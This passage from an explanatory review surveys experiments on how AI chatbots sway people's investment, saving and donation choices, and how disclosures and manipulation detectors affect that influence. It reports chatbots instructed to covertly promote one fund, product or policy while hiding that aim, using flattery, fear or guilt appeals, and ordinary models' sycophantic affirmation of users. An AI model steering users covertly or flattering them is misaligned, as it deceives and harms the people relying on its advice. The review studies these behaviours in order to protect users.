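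Participants then divided the imaginary money again. Akbulut and colleagues counted people who had first favoured the other fund and now put most of their money in the promoted one. Among those who had already favoured the promoted fund or split the money evenly, they counted people who moved at least half of their money in the other fund to the promoted one.

| Result | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
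|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Moved further into the promoted fund | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Asked to consult a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Staked bonus money on their plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |

The chatbot clearly outperformed the cards on every measure except requests for an adviser. Telling it to manipulate people had little effect beyond that of giving it the goal, and clearly increased only the share of people who moved further into the promoted fund.

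For the bonus decision, participants got an extra £1 in the British version or $1 in the American one, which they could keep or invest in their plan. The researchers told them that a replay of past markets would double the money, leave it unchanged or halve it, but explained at the end that no replay had taken place. This was the only decision in the finance task with money apparently at stake, but it doesn't show whether people followed the chatbot. Investing the bonus counted the same whichever fund the plan favoured, so it measures confidence in the plan or a taste for gambling. Investing wasn't necessarily a mistake either, because if doubling and halving were equally likely, an invested dollar would be worth more than $1 on average.

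### One-sided cards in the control group

The cards were as one-sided as the chatbot, with three arguments for one fund and three against the other, so the gap between 35% and 62% leaves out any effect of the cards' own bias. If balanced cards had led 25% of people to switch, for example, the one-sided cards would account for 10 points, and the effect of non-explicit steering would be 37 points instead of 27.

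However, some of the gap may come from the conversation itself rather than its slant. Five rounds of conversation take more time and thought than six cards, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that chatting helped people engage with the technical details. Nobody talked to a version of Gemini that had no goal, so the comparison can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of slant.

The strength of the cards also affects comparisons between topics. The odds of moving further into a favoured fund were 4.8 times as high with explicit steering as with the cards. In parallel experiments on public policy and health supplements, the odds ratios for strengthening an existing leaning were 1.5 and 1.0. Finance has the highest ratio because its cards worked on only 17% of people, compared with 47% in policy and 58% in health. Explicit steering strengthened existing leanings in 49% of people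 in finance, fewer than in policy (56%) or health (59%). Akbulut and colleagues point out that differences between the cards may explain part of the pattern. Even without a comparison to the cards, though, explicit steering made more people switch sides in finance (65%) than in policy (49%) or health (55%).

In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, yet the two versions changed people's views about equally often. People changed their views less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, perhaps because they resented the appeals, or because the model used them when someone was already resisting. In health, however, explicit steering switched clearly more people than non-explicit steering, so the tactics are not always useless.

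In the finance task, Indian participants differed clearly from British and American ones in how often they moved further into a favoured fund, asked for an adviser and staked their bonus. British and American participants differed clearly from each other only in staking the bonus. These tests pool everyone, including the people who saw cards, so they show that people in India responded differently to the task as a whole, but not whether the chatbot had more influence there. Indian participants also chose from a different set of funds, with different gains and losses.

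### What a right answer leaves out

The technology fund in the DeepMind task may be a reasonable choice for someone who can afford to lose a quarter of their money, so nobody can say which participants chose badly. Most opinions about refugees and most choices between novels can't be called mistakes either. Researchers can measure influence in those experiments, but whether it did harm is open to argument. Moving to a dominated fund, however, is a mistake whatever the investor's taste for risk. Each case in Sabour and colleagues' study also had a best option, but only for an imaginary shopper.

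Bias is also easier to detect when there is a right answer, because an auditor can calculate which fund is better and count how often an assistant recommends the other. Greubel and colleagues propose that if two products offer the same benefits, but one never pays more than the other and sometimes pays less, a firm should not recommend the lower-paying one without documenting a reason specific to the client.

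Greubel and colleagues had to remove most of what makes investing difficult, though, so that the choice would have a right answer. Their investors had decided how much to invest before they received any advice, and the funds had no history, taxes or differences in risk. Someone choosing a real fund can look it up on a comparison site, ask a relative or wait a week. Firms do sell products that are worse than an available alternative for any buyer, but many disputes about financial advice concern products that would have suited a different customer.

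*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) is closer to that situation. In it, 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions chose a pension portfolio, saw one recommended by AI and could then revise their choice. The study randomly showed them either a fairly aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one from GPT-4o. The recommendations differed this much even though both models came from the same company. Each portfolio could suit some people, so the study measures how much of the difference between the recommendations carries over into people's final choices, without classifying those choices as good or bad.

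In practice, customers may have a human adviser as well as an AI. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Greubel and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment on investment decisions, found that adding a human adviser can make customers more willing to follow AI-generated advice. An adviser who passes on biased AI advice might therefore increase its influence, though a good adviser might also catch the bias.

Whether someone invests at all can matter more than which of two similar funds they pick. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, an incentivised experiment with 374 people, participants with access to a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and to stay in it. That could help a young person with savings but hurt someone who will need the money soon.

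## Does an assistant's advice change how much people save, spend or give?

An assistant might influence how much money people have to invest, as well as which fund they choose. It could persuade them to spend less, save more or give more away. Widely used models tend to recommend saving, but there is much less evidence on whether people follow that advice.

### What models recommend

To find out what ordinary people would hear from an AI adviser, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to one. The first message described the writer's finances, the second asked how much to spend over the coming year, and the third asked how to invest. The researchers then simulated what would happen to people who followed the replies for life:

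1. A simulated person has an age, an income, a job or no job, and some savings.
2. The researchers pick a message by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and replace its figures with those of the simulated person.
3. GPT-5.2 replies, and a second model turns the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The simulated person does exactly that. A year passes, in which they may lose their job or see share prices fall, and the process starts again.

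Almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by the age of 30. Around 40% of the real people who wrote the messages had less than that, according to *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), an article about the study from Stanford's business school. The replies often brought up caution unprompted. About 83% mentioned liquidity (keeping money within easy reach), although only 6% of the writers had raised it. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

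This looks like a latent slant toward saving. Tim de Silva, one of the researchers, told Blumberg that it may come from the training text, much of which describes how most people save too little. The advice is also mostly good by the standards of economic theory, under which people should keep a reserve for bad years and hold a broad mix of shares.

In some respects, though, GPT-5.2 recommended less spending than the theory does. It advised people who lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid doing so, and it advised retired people to draw on their savings too slowly. This was partly due to how the questions were worded; the recommended spending became steadier when the researchers wrote a more detailed message that asked for lifetime planning.

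All of this evidence concerns the advice itself rather than how people respond to it. The simulated people follow every recommendation for decades, whereas a real person might follow one for a month, or reply that they can't cut their rent. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if people followed the advice, and Choukhmane and colleagues leave open how many would.

### Different questions, different advice

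Choukhmane and colleagues also ran the simulation separately with messages from different groups. Average wealth at age 60 was about 5% higher with men's messages than with women's. The gap was similar between people with high and low financial literacy, and between people who had and had not used AI for financial guidance. Blumberg puts the gaps at nearly $60,000 for women, nearly $50,000 for the less financially literate and nearly $100,000 for people new to AI advice. The last figure seems inconsistent with the paper's 29 July version, in which all three gaps are between 4% and 6%.

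Women more often used words such as "family", "grocery" and "loan", while men more often used "portfolio" and "crypto". GPT-5.2 told women more about emergency savings and men more about shares. To separate the effect of wording from that of gender itself, the researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added a random label, such as "I am a man". When men's and women's messages carried the same label, about two-thirds of the gap in recommended stock funds remained, so that part came from the wording. The other third came from the label, as GPT-5.2 recommended more stock funds when the same message appeared to come from a man. Labels for race made essentially no difference.

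The effect of the label is a latent slant that depends on who is asking. The effect of the wording is harder to classify, because a person who asks about grocery bills needs an answer about grocery bills. A smaller share in stocks isn't necessarily worse, because stocks earn more on average but can also lose more. Blumberg reports that the researchers can't tell whether the gap reflects bias in the training data or reasonable assumptions that women are more cautious and live longer. A longer life could also be a reason to hold more stocks, because a longer retirement costs more.

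In these simulations, the gender gap came from investments. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026), an audit of AI advice in India, also found a gender gap in savings targets. In one example, the AI advised a man to save at least 10% of his monthly income and a woman to save a small amount regularly, "even if it is just Rs. 100". In another, the recommended emergency fund covered six months of expenses for the man and three for the woman. These examples don't show how large the gap is on average. A woman given the lower target might stop once she reached it, although nobody has tested this.

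### A five-minute conversation about inflation

*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) is the most direct test of whether advice changes spending. In July 2026, the researchers recruited about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group learned what inflation had been. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third group did both, and the control group did neither. Participants then reported their expectations and spending plans, and divided an imaginary windfall among assets. The researchers also measured actual spending.

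They were interested in the pass-through from expectations to spending, meaning how much a person's spending changes for each extra percentage point of inflation they expect. In standard economic models, people who expect prices to rise faster buy sooner. Suppose that the inflation fact raises expectations by two points, and that the four groups report these invented averages:

| Group | Expected inflation | Planned monthly spending |
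|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3% | $2,000 |
| Inflation fact | 5% | $2,020 |
| Conversation | 3% | $1,980 |
| Fact and conversation | 5% | $1,960 |

Without the conversation, two extra points of expected inflation raise spending by $20, so the pass-through is $10 per point. With it, they lower spending by $20, so the pass-through is minus $10 per point.

In the real conversations, participants mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. Gorodnichenko and Heil found that this advice changed the pass-through to both planned and actual spending. The conversations had little effect on how uncertain people felt about inflation, how they explained it or how well they understood economic concepts. They conclude that households may know what is coming but not how to respond.

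If that is right, an assistant can change how people act on a belief without changing the belief. A survey that covered only opinions on the economy would then miss the influence.

The direction of the change is harder to interpret, because economists disagree about how people respond to expected inflation without advice. *Monetary Policy According to Households* (Grigoli, Sandri and colleagues, 2026) found that American households consume less when they expect higher inflation. An experiment described in a review by Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2024) found that people with such expectations spent more on everyday goods in the following months, though apparently less on durable goods such as cars. Advice to cut back would strengthen the fall in consumption found in the first study, but weaken or reverse the rise in everyday spending found in the second.

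Pass-through can also change without any change in average spending. If both conversation groups in the invented table spent $40 more, the pass-through would still be minus $10, but people who had the conversation would spend as much on average as people who did not. The trial also compared a conversation with no conversation, so it can't separate the effect of the assistant's lean toward cutting back from the effect of spending five minutes on one's budget. An assistant that recommended buying early would be a useful comparison.

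The researchers measured spending at most about four months after the conversation. They registered the trial as *Information Delivery Formats and Economic Decision-Making* (2026), with the intervention due to end by 30 September, and the paper is dated 22 November. Participants came from Prolific, an online survey panel, so the figures for actual spending are presumably self-reported.

### Giving away part of a prize

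In one experiment, advice made no clear difference to how much people chose to donate. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered British participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Participants knew the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion.

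Donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. Chance could easily explain these differences. Maier and colleagues conclude that neither kind of advice changed behaviour, but the data don't rule out an effect of AI advice. Donations were £4.60 lower after AI advice than without advice, with a 95% confidence interval from about £10 lower to about £1 higher, so AI advice may have reduced donations somewhat but didn't increase them much.

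Participants rated the AI nearly one standard deviation higher than the human advisers for being rational, trustworthy and convincing. It also wrote about eight times as many words and was more likely to give reasons for its recommendations. But the answers people gave before the chat still strongly predicted their final ones. Some people may have felt bound to the figure they had already entered, which would have weakened any effect of the advice.

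The researchers gave ChatGPT-5.5 the rules of the decision and told it to stay on topic, but did not tell it to favour either side. When they asked it directly how it would split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 tries. In conversation, however, it suggested an average of £36.70 when it named an amount, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It adapted to each person and affirmed what they wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. A slant that appears when researchers question a model directly may therefore be much weaker in conversation, and some slants could presumably appear only in conversation.

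### Flattering advice that narrows differences

If an assistant mostly agrees with people, its advice might make generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this by giving 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing money between oneself and a stranger, contributing to a common pot, choosing investments and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

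The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for the side a participant leaned toward than against it. Even so, it brought the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but it still didn't push people further apart than they were without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users extract useful information from the advice and make some allowance for flattery. In tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 SD. The gap also narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments, although this is only a correlation. People who chatted for longer did not converge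 more, which makes extra thinking time a less likely explanation.

The experiment suggests that advice may have changed donations without changing the average, if it led selfish people to give more and generous people to give less. Maier and colleagues mainly compared averages, so they could have missed such changes, though people's first and final answers were strongly linked, which suggests that most changes were not large.

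### Why one kind of advice moved people and another didn't

The simplest explanation for the different results is that only the inflation assistant gave most people the same advice, which was to cut back. The donation adviser fitted its suggestions to each person, and the chatbot in the sycophancy experiment mostly argued for whatever the participant already preferred, so any effects differed from person to person and could largely cancel out in the average.

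The tasks also differed in how much people needed advice. Someone who expects higher inflation may not know whether to pay off a loan, buy a fridge or do nothing. How much of a prize to share with a charity depends more on the person's values, and a chatbot can add few relevant facts beyond explaining what the charity does.

The small stakes probably don't explain why donations did not change. If there was one prize for the roughly 420 people who decided, promising an extra £10 cost each of them about two pence on average. The investors in Greubel and colleagues' study also had only pence at stake, yet many followed the advice of a chatbot told to promote one side and chose the worse fund. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI. An assistant told to argue for giving, or for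 keeping the money, might therefore have changed donations too.

The inflation trial had about 4,000 participants, far more than the donation experiment, so an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation could be clear in the inflation trial but go undetected in the donation experiment.

### Impatience without any slant

An assistant may affect saving even when its advice doesn't lean either way. *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Yuanyuan Li and colleagues in which participants imagined booking a holiday and asked either a human specialist or a chatbot for advice. Everyone waited twenty seconds and, before seeing any travel options, chose between a $30 rebate now and a $35 rebate in four weeks. Those waiting for the chatbot were more likely to take the $30, and the four weeks felt longer to them.

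Waiting four weeks would have earned an extra 17%, far more than a savings account pays in a year. No adviser had recommended taking the money early. Li and colleagues think people associate computers with speed, which makes their sense of time run faster while they wait, so later delays seem longer.

Several of their other experiments fit this explanation. The effect disappeared when participants learned that the computer was deliberately taking extra time to analyse the data. It also disappeared in an investment version when the advice came immediately, and in a mobile phone version when the researchers gave the date of the later payment instead of the length of the wait. An operator could easily use the last result by showing "17 October" instead of "in one month".

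The effect doesn't always encourage spending. When a computer selected the options for a car loan, participants preferred shorter loans with higher monthly payments, apparently because the years of repayment seemed longer. Shorter loans usually cost less interest. Li and colleagues found the same preference in 2022 data from LendingTree, a website that uses an algorithm to select loans, but its customers may have been more eager than other borrowers to repay quickly. The holiday in the travel experiment was imaginary, so it is uncertain how often a short wait would lead people to give up five real dollars.

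### What spending records could add

None of these experiments used bank records to measure how AI advice affected spending. The rebate choice was part of an imagined purchase, the donation was a promise that took effect only if the person won, and the inflation trial relied on participants' plans and, most likely, their own reports of their spending. People often misremember what they spent, and someone who has just promised an assistant to cut back may report having done so even if they haven't.

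Records do exist for investments. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied an American wealth platform that introduced an assistant built on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024, and linked customers' questions to their later trades. Investors started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could compare changes among those who had started with changes among those who had not. Using it raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. Choukhmane and colleagues found that models lean in the same direction, and the shift suggests that some people do act on ordinary AI advice with their own money.

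But the investors chose when to start using the assistant. Someone who has just resolved to sort out their finances may open the assistant and buy an index fund, but might have bought the fund anyway. Baldinger's comparison accounts for lasting differences between investors, but can't fully account for a change of mind that coincides with starting to use the assistant. Moving money from single stocks to an index fund also doesn't show whether anyone saved more.

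*Essays on Economics of Beliefs* (Galashin, 2023) describes the closest experiment on spending, which did not involve AI. Researchers gave 2,872 credit card customers of a large bank expert forecasts of inflation and the exchange rate, then tracked their card transactions. The forecasts strongly changed what customers expected, but their spending and stated plans did not change as standard economic models predict. Gorodnichenko and Heil think advice can close this gap between what people know and what they do. A bank could test their idea by randomly giving some customers an assistant along with the forecast, though it would need many customers because card spending varies so much from month to month.

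## Do users notice the slant, and do warnings protect them?

Many of the experiments on politics, shopping and investing hid the slant, and few participants noticed it. Researchers have therefore tried alerting people with labels, warnings and software that comments on a conversation as it happens. Some of these cut the assistant's influence by half or more, while others made no measurable difference.

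### How many people notice

After the book-shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Only 22.3% of people in the persuasion chat said yes, as did 14.6% in the subtle chat, where the model was also told to hide its aim. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the chatbot had favoured. On average, 80.1% of the books they named in the persuasion chat were sponsored, compared with 68.0% in the subtle chat.

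The researchers combine both answers in a score they call detection accuracy. A participant who reported a bias scores the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero. The average score was 17.9% in the persuasion chat and 9.5% in the subtle chat. In the persuasion chat, 22.3% of participants reported a bias and scored 80.1% on average, so the average for all participants was 0.223 × 80.1%, or 17.9%. The average score is lower than the share of people who reported a bias, which was 14.6% in the subtle chat.

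Even 14.6% may be too high, because some people say yes to any question about bias. In the placement chat, the model described every book neutrally but put sponsored books first. The score there was 3.6%, and people who reported a bias named the right books 37.6% of the time. Dividing 3.6% by 37.6% suggests that about one person in ten reported a bias in that chat. Hidden persuasion raised that share by only about five percentage points.

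In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study of slanted autocomplete, about three-quarters of participants called the biased suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and Dolan reports that most denied being influenced. The suggestions may have shaped some of these judgements, since people they had persuaded would have less reason to see them as slanted.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) gave 150 Americans a button for flagging manipulative messages during a conversation. Participants planned a week in Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to do something manipulative at ten fixed points, such as flattering the participant, claiming to have human memories, or describing one hotel warmly and its rival in a single flat sentence. Four out of five participants flagged none of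 these messages. They may have noticed more than they flagged, because someone busy choosing a hotel may not bother to click. Flattery seems to have been especially hard to spot. Participants flagged it 4% of the time and followed the suggestion that came with it 77% of the time.

Noticing is not always enough, either, since Werner and colleagues' assistant swayed people's choice of novel although most of them recognised the steering.

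### Disclosures that changed little

In their second autocomplete experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that the result surprised the team, because similar warnings and explanations can protect people against misinformation.

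However, the experiment may have been too small to detect partial protection. If the researchers split the 1,097 participants evenly among a control group, an unwarned group and two warned groups, each group had about 270 people. If the suggestions moved people by about 0.3 SD, as they seem to have in the first experiment, a warning that halved the effect would make a difference of 0.15 SD, which is close to the smallest difference that groups of this size can reliably detect.

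Salvi and colleagues tested the kind of disclosure that shoppers know from search engines. They told one group in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled each promoted book "Sponsored". Of this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% in the unlabelled persuasion chat. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the labelled group, like the subtle one, took part later. But the labels may still have helped, since a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range from a 12-point drop to a 1-point rise. The observed drop of 5.7 points is about a sixth of the effect of persuasion, measured against the 26.8% who chose a sponsored book in the placement chat.

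Even with labels on the screen, the detection score reached only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may not have thought of sponsorship as a form of bias. After the researchers explained the experiment at the end, the share of people keeping their book instead of taking a dollar fell by 5.0 points in the labelled group, about as much as in the groups without labels. Perhaps people hadn't taken in the labels, or perhaps they learned only then that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them.

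In the investment experiment, Greubel and colleagues told users of the bank's chatbot that another participant, who represented the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on which fund the user chose. The researchers expected this to make users more sceptical, but the chatbot was about as influential as before. Reversing the direction of its advice changed the share of correct choices by 54.8 percentage points with the disclosure and 52.8 without it. This null result is more precise than the one for book labels, as the standard errors are consistent with the disclosure reducing the chatbot's influence by up to about a fifth, but not by half.

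However, the researchers didn't say which fund would earn the bonus, so investors couldn't tell whether the advice served them or the bank. Presenting the chatbot as the bank's own may also have made it seem more expert, which could have offset some of the investors' suspicion.

### Disclosures that halved the effect

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether knowing this protects people. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. All of them read that a campaign promoting the policy was contacting them. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and was instructed to persuade through facts and evidence and not to reveal this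 goal.

A third of the participants got no further information. Another third saw the EU's label for AI-generated content on a card before the chat and on a banner during it. The rest saw the same label, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would take and that it should conceal its aim.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label alone. Quoting the instructions cut the rise to 6.3 points. The AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group said so afterwards, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label falsely remembered one.

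Less detailed warnings can work too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a few sentences before they talked to a chatbot that argued against their view, or for a randomly chosen side if they had no strong view. Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

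In the Grok experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This made no detectable difference, perhaps because users can see which side a chatbot is arguing for when it does so openly. Knowing the direction of a slant might be more useful when the slant is hidden.

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether warnings about political bias in ChatGPT make it less persuasive. Their 2,144 American participants each believed at least one claim that most economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to correct that belief in three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the party they opposed. Others read a stronger warning that added possible political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from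 that party. The shorter warning reduced ChatGPT's effect by 23% and the stronger one by 28%. A third message mentioned bias without saying which way it leaned, and added that AI companies try to correct it. People who read that message were clearly easier to persuade than those who read either warning.

The 28% reduction and the 52% reduction that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr achieved by quoting the instructions are similar in absolute terms, at about a quarter of an SD each. The percentages differ because ChatGPT was more persuasive to begin with, moving unwarned people by 0.84 SD.

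The largest reduction came from an interface that commented on the chatbot's replies during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was pursuing a harmful hidden goal. For one group, the interface pointed out manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies, such as flattery or appeals to authority, and explained how each tactic might work on the reader and what hidden incentive it could serve. Beliefs in this group moved 78% less toward the chatbot's goal than in the group without the interface.

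Smith and colleagues tested an early version on 12 volunteers, who liked short tags under the messages but rarely used a side panel with a full record of the tactics. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found signs that warnings can work well when they demand little of the user. In their experiment, a cartoon dog barked when software detected manipulation, named the suspected type and asked the user to reconsider. Participants who could dismiss this warning followed 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% in the control group. Those who had to type a reply before continuing followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either figure. Participants given one of two kinds of briefing before the task followed about 60%, also not clearly different from the control group. With only 30 people per group, these weaker results don't show that briefings or typed replies fail.

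*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a longer lesson, in which participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They became less susceptible to AI persuasion, but neither their self-rated knowledge of AI nor their trust in it explained the change.

| Experiment | What participants learned | Change in the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The autocomplete is biased | None detected |
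| Greubel and colleagues | The bank has a stake in your choice | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, label only | This is an AI | None, within narrow limits |
| Salvi and colleagues | These books are sponsored | About a sixth smaller, possibly by chance |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, stronger message | ChatGPT is biased against your party | 28% smaller |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have instructions to persuade you | 48% smaller |
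| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, instructions quoted | This AI has these instructions | About half as large |
| Smith and colleagues | These are its tactics and hidden incentives | 78% smaller |

### Why some disclosures work better

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment shows directly that telling people an AI's aim works better than telling them it is an AI, because the two groups differed in nothing else. It also suggests why the bank's disclosure failed. Their control group knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, and Greubel and colleagues' investors knew that the bank had a stake, but neither group knew that the chatbot had instructions to serve those interests. Yet Salvi and colleagues told shoppers that the chatbot would promote products, and showed them which ones, with little effect, so knowing the aim can't be the whole explanation.

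Perhaps people resist influence from an opponent but tolerate it from a salesperson, since shoppers have seen sponsored results for decades and may regard them as normal. But hostility doesn't seem necessary for a warning to work, since Orchinik and Rand didn't present the AI as anyone's enemy. People also aren't always indifferent to commercial slants. In the Paris task, half of the control group chose a hotel that the chatbot had praised, although it cost more and had lower ratings than its rival, compared with 13% of those given the dismissible warning. That is about 15 people compared with 4, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it is hard to explain if warnings about commercial bias do nothing.

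A better explanation may be that a warning helps only if people have something else to rely on. Participants in the Paris task could look up the hotels' prices and ratings, and people discussing politics could fall back on the opinions they already held. But the investors had to do a calculation to find the better fund, and the shoppers were choosing among five books that all matched their request. Someone who learns that a book is sponsored may still want to read it, and has no particular reason to think the other four are better.

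A warning may also be harder to use when people write with an assistant than when they talk to one. Warned participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, and those who saw the instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment said they had thought of more counterarguments. Writers can't argue with autocomplete, and once they accept or adapt a suggestion, the argument is in their own essay and distrusting the AI doesn't remove it. But nobody seems to have tested the same warning with both a chatbot and a writing tool, and the autocomplete experiments also differed from the chatbot ones in topic, model and size.

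Warnings might also change what people report more than what they think. People don't like to look gullible, and participants who have just read that an AI would try to manipulate them can guess that the researchers hope to see resistance. All four of the larger reductions in the table come mainly from survey answers, while the choices of funds and books, which had small but real consequences, hardly changed. Orchinik and Rand did include a donation decision with real money in their housing experiment, but averaged it with four survey questions. A difference between what people report and what they think can't explain why warnings about autocomplete failed, because that experiment also measured opinions with a survey. Still, it would be useful to test the successful warnings on choices where people have something to lose.

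The warnings that worked were also mostly aimed at chatbots that argued for one side of a single topic. The main exception is the interface by Smith and colleagues, whose chatbot gave everyday advice with a hidden goal. Someone reading the slanted reply about the tax refund would find no tactic to resist, and they couldn't work out what the reply left out just from knowing that an AI may be selective.

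### Warnings against accurate answers

DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to be truthful and had it correct what most economists consider misconceptions. Some participants also read a message saying that ChatGPT leaned toward the opposing party, which could not have been true for both Republicans and Democrats. The stronger version of this message reduced the share of people who completely gave up their misconception to 22.1%, from 34.4% without a message. A politician could use the same method to get supporters to ignore an accurate answer.

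The stronger message also slightly lowered general trust in AI chatbots (by 0.10 SD) and made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (by 0.20 SD). Orchinik and Rand's more general warning had no clear effect on trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.83 points out of 100 (with an interval from a drop of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69). That is encouraging, but they measured only stated trust and didn't test whether people still accepted particular correct answers. *Train Yourself as an LLM* also found no change in trust, so people can evidently become harder to persuade without saying they trust AI less.

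A warning could make users discount good advice as well as bad. In Greubel and colleagues' study, a neutrally presented chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 points when its advice was good and lowered it by 29.3 points when its advice was bad. If a warning halved both effects, the share of correct choices would rise by 14.7 points among investors with a slanted chatbot and fall by 11.8 points among those with a helpful one. The warning would then improve choices overall only if the chatbot promoted the worse fund at least 45% of the time (11.8 / (11.8 + 14.7)). A blanket warning on a mostly honest assistant could therefore do more harm than good, unless people used it to decide when to check the advice.

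### Software that looks for manipulation

A warning that appears only when an answer is slanted would avoid this problem, but the slant has to be detected reliably. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared nine openly available models as detectors and chose Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed with their script on 92% of messages in a test. During the experiment, agreement fell to about 80%.

Most of the errors were false alarms. Each participant received 28 messages, of which 10 were meant to be manipulative. On average, the software missed 1.3 of the 10 and flagged 4.4 of the other 18, so about a third of its alarms were on messages meant to be neutral. The script isn't a perfect standard, because GPT-4o sometimes failed to follow it or was manipulative without instructions. But when two of the researchers checked a sample, each found manipulation in only 2% of the supposedly neutral messages, so most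 of these alarms were probably false.

False alarms would be a much bigger problem in ordinary use, where manipulative messages are presumably rarer than 10 in 28. If one message in a hundred were manipulative and the software made errors at the same rates, then out of 10,000 messages it would correctly flag about 87 of the 100 manipulative ones and wrongly flag about 2,400 of the rest. Only about one alarm in 29 would be right, and most users would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

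Detecting manipulative language also does little to predict whether people's beliefs will change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on matters such as careers, money and loneliness. In some groups the model had a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial. The researchers then scored the conversations with methods from earlier work on detecting manipulation and deception. Nearly all the scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. The most closely related score, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

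Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict the change in belief directly from the conversation and the person's starting belief. These predictions did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but even the best model's were off by an average of 14.3 points out of 100. Predicting no change for everyone would have been almost as accurate, because beliefs moved by an average of about 16 points, up or down.

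These tools look for signs of manipulation in a single message or conversation. They are better suited to detecting flattery and false urgency than a slight preference for one political side or mattress company, because they have no more to compare the conversation with than the user does.

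## How long do the shifts last, and does repeated use add to them?

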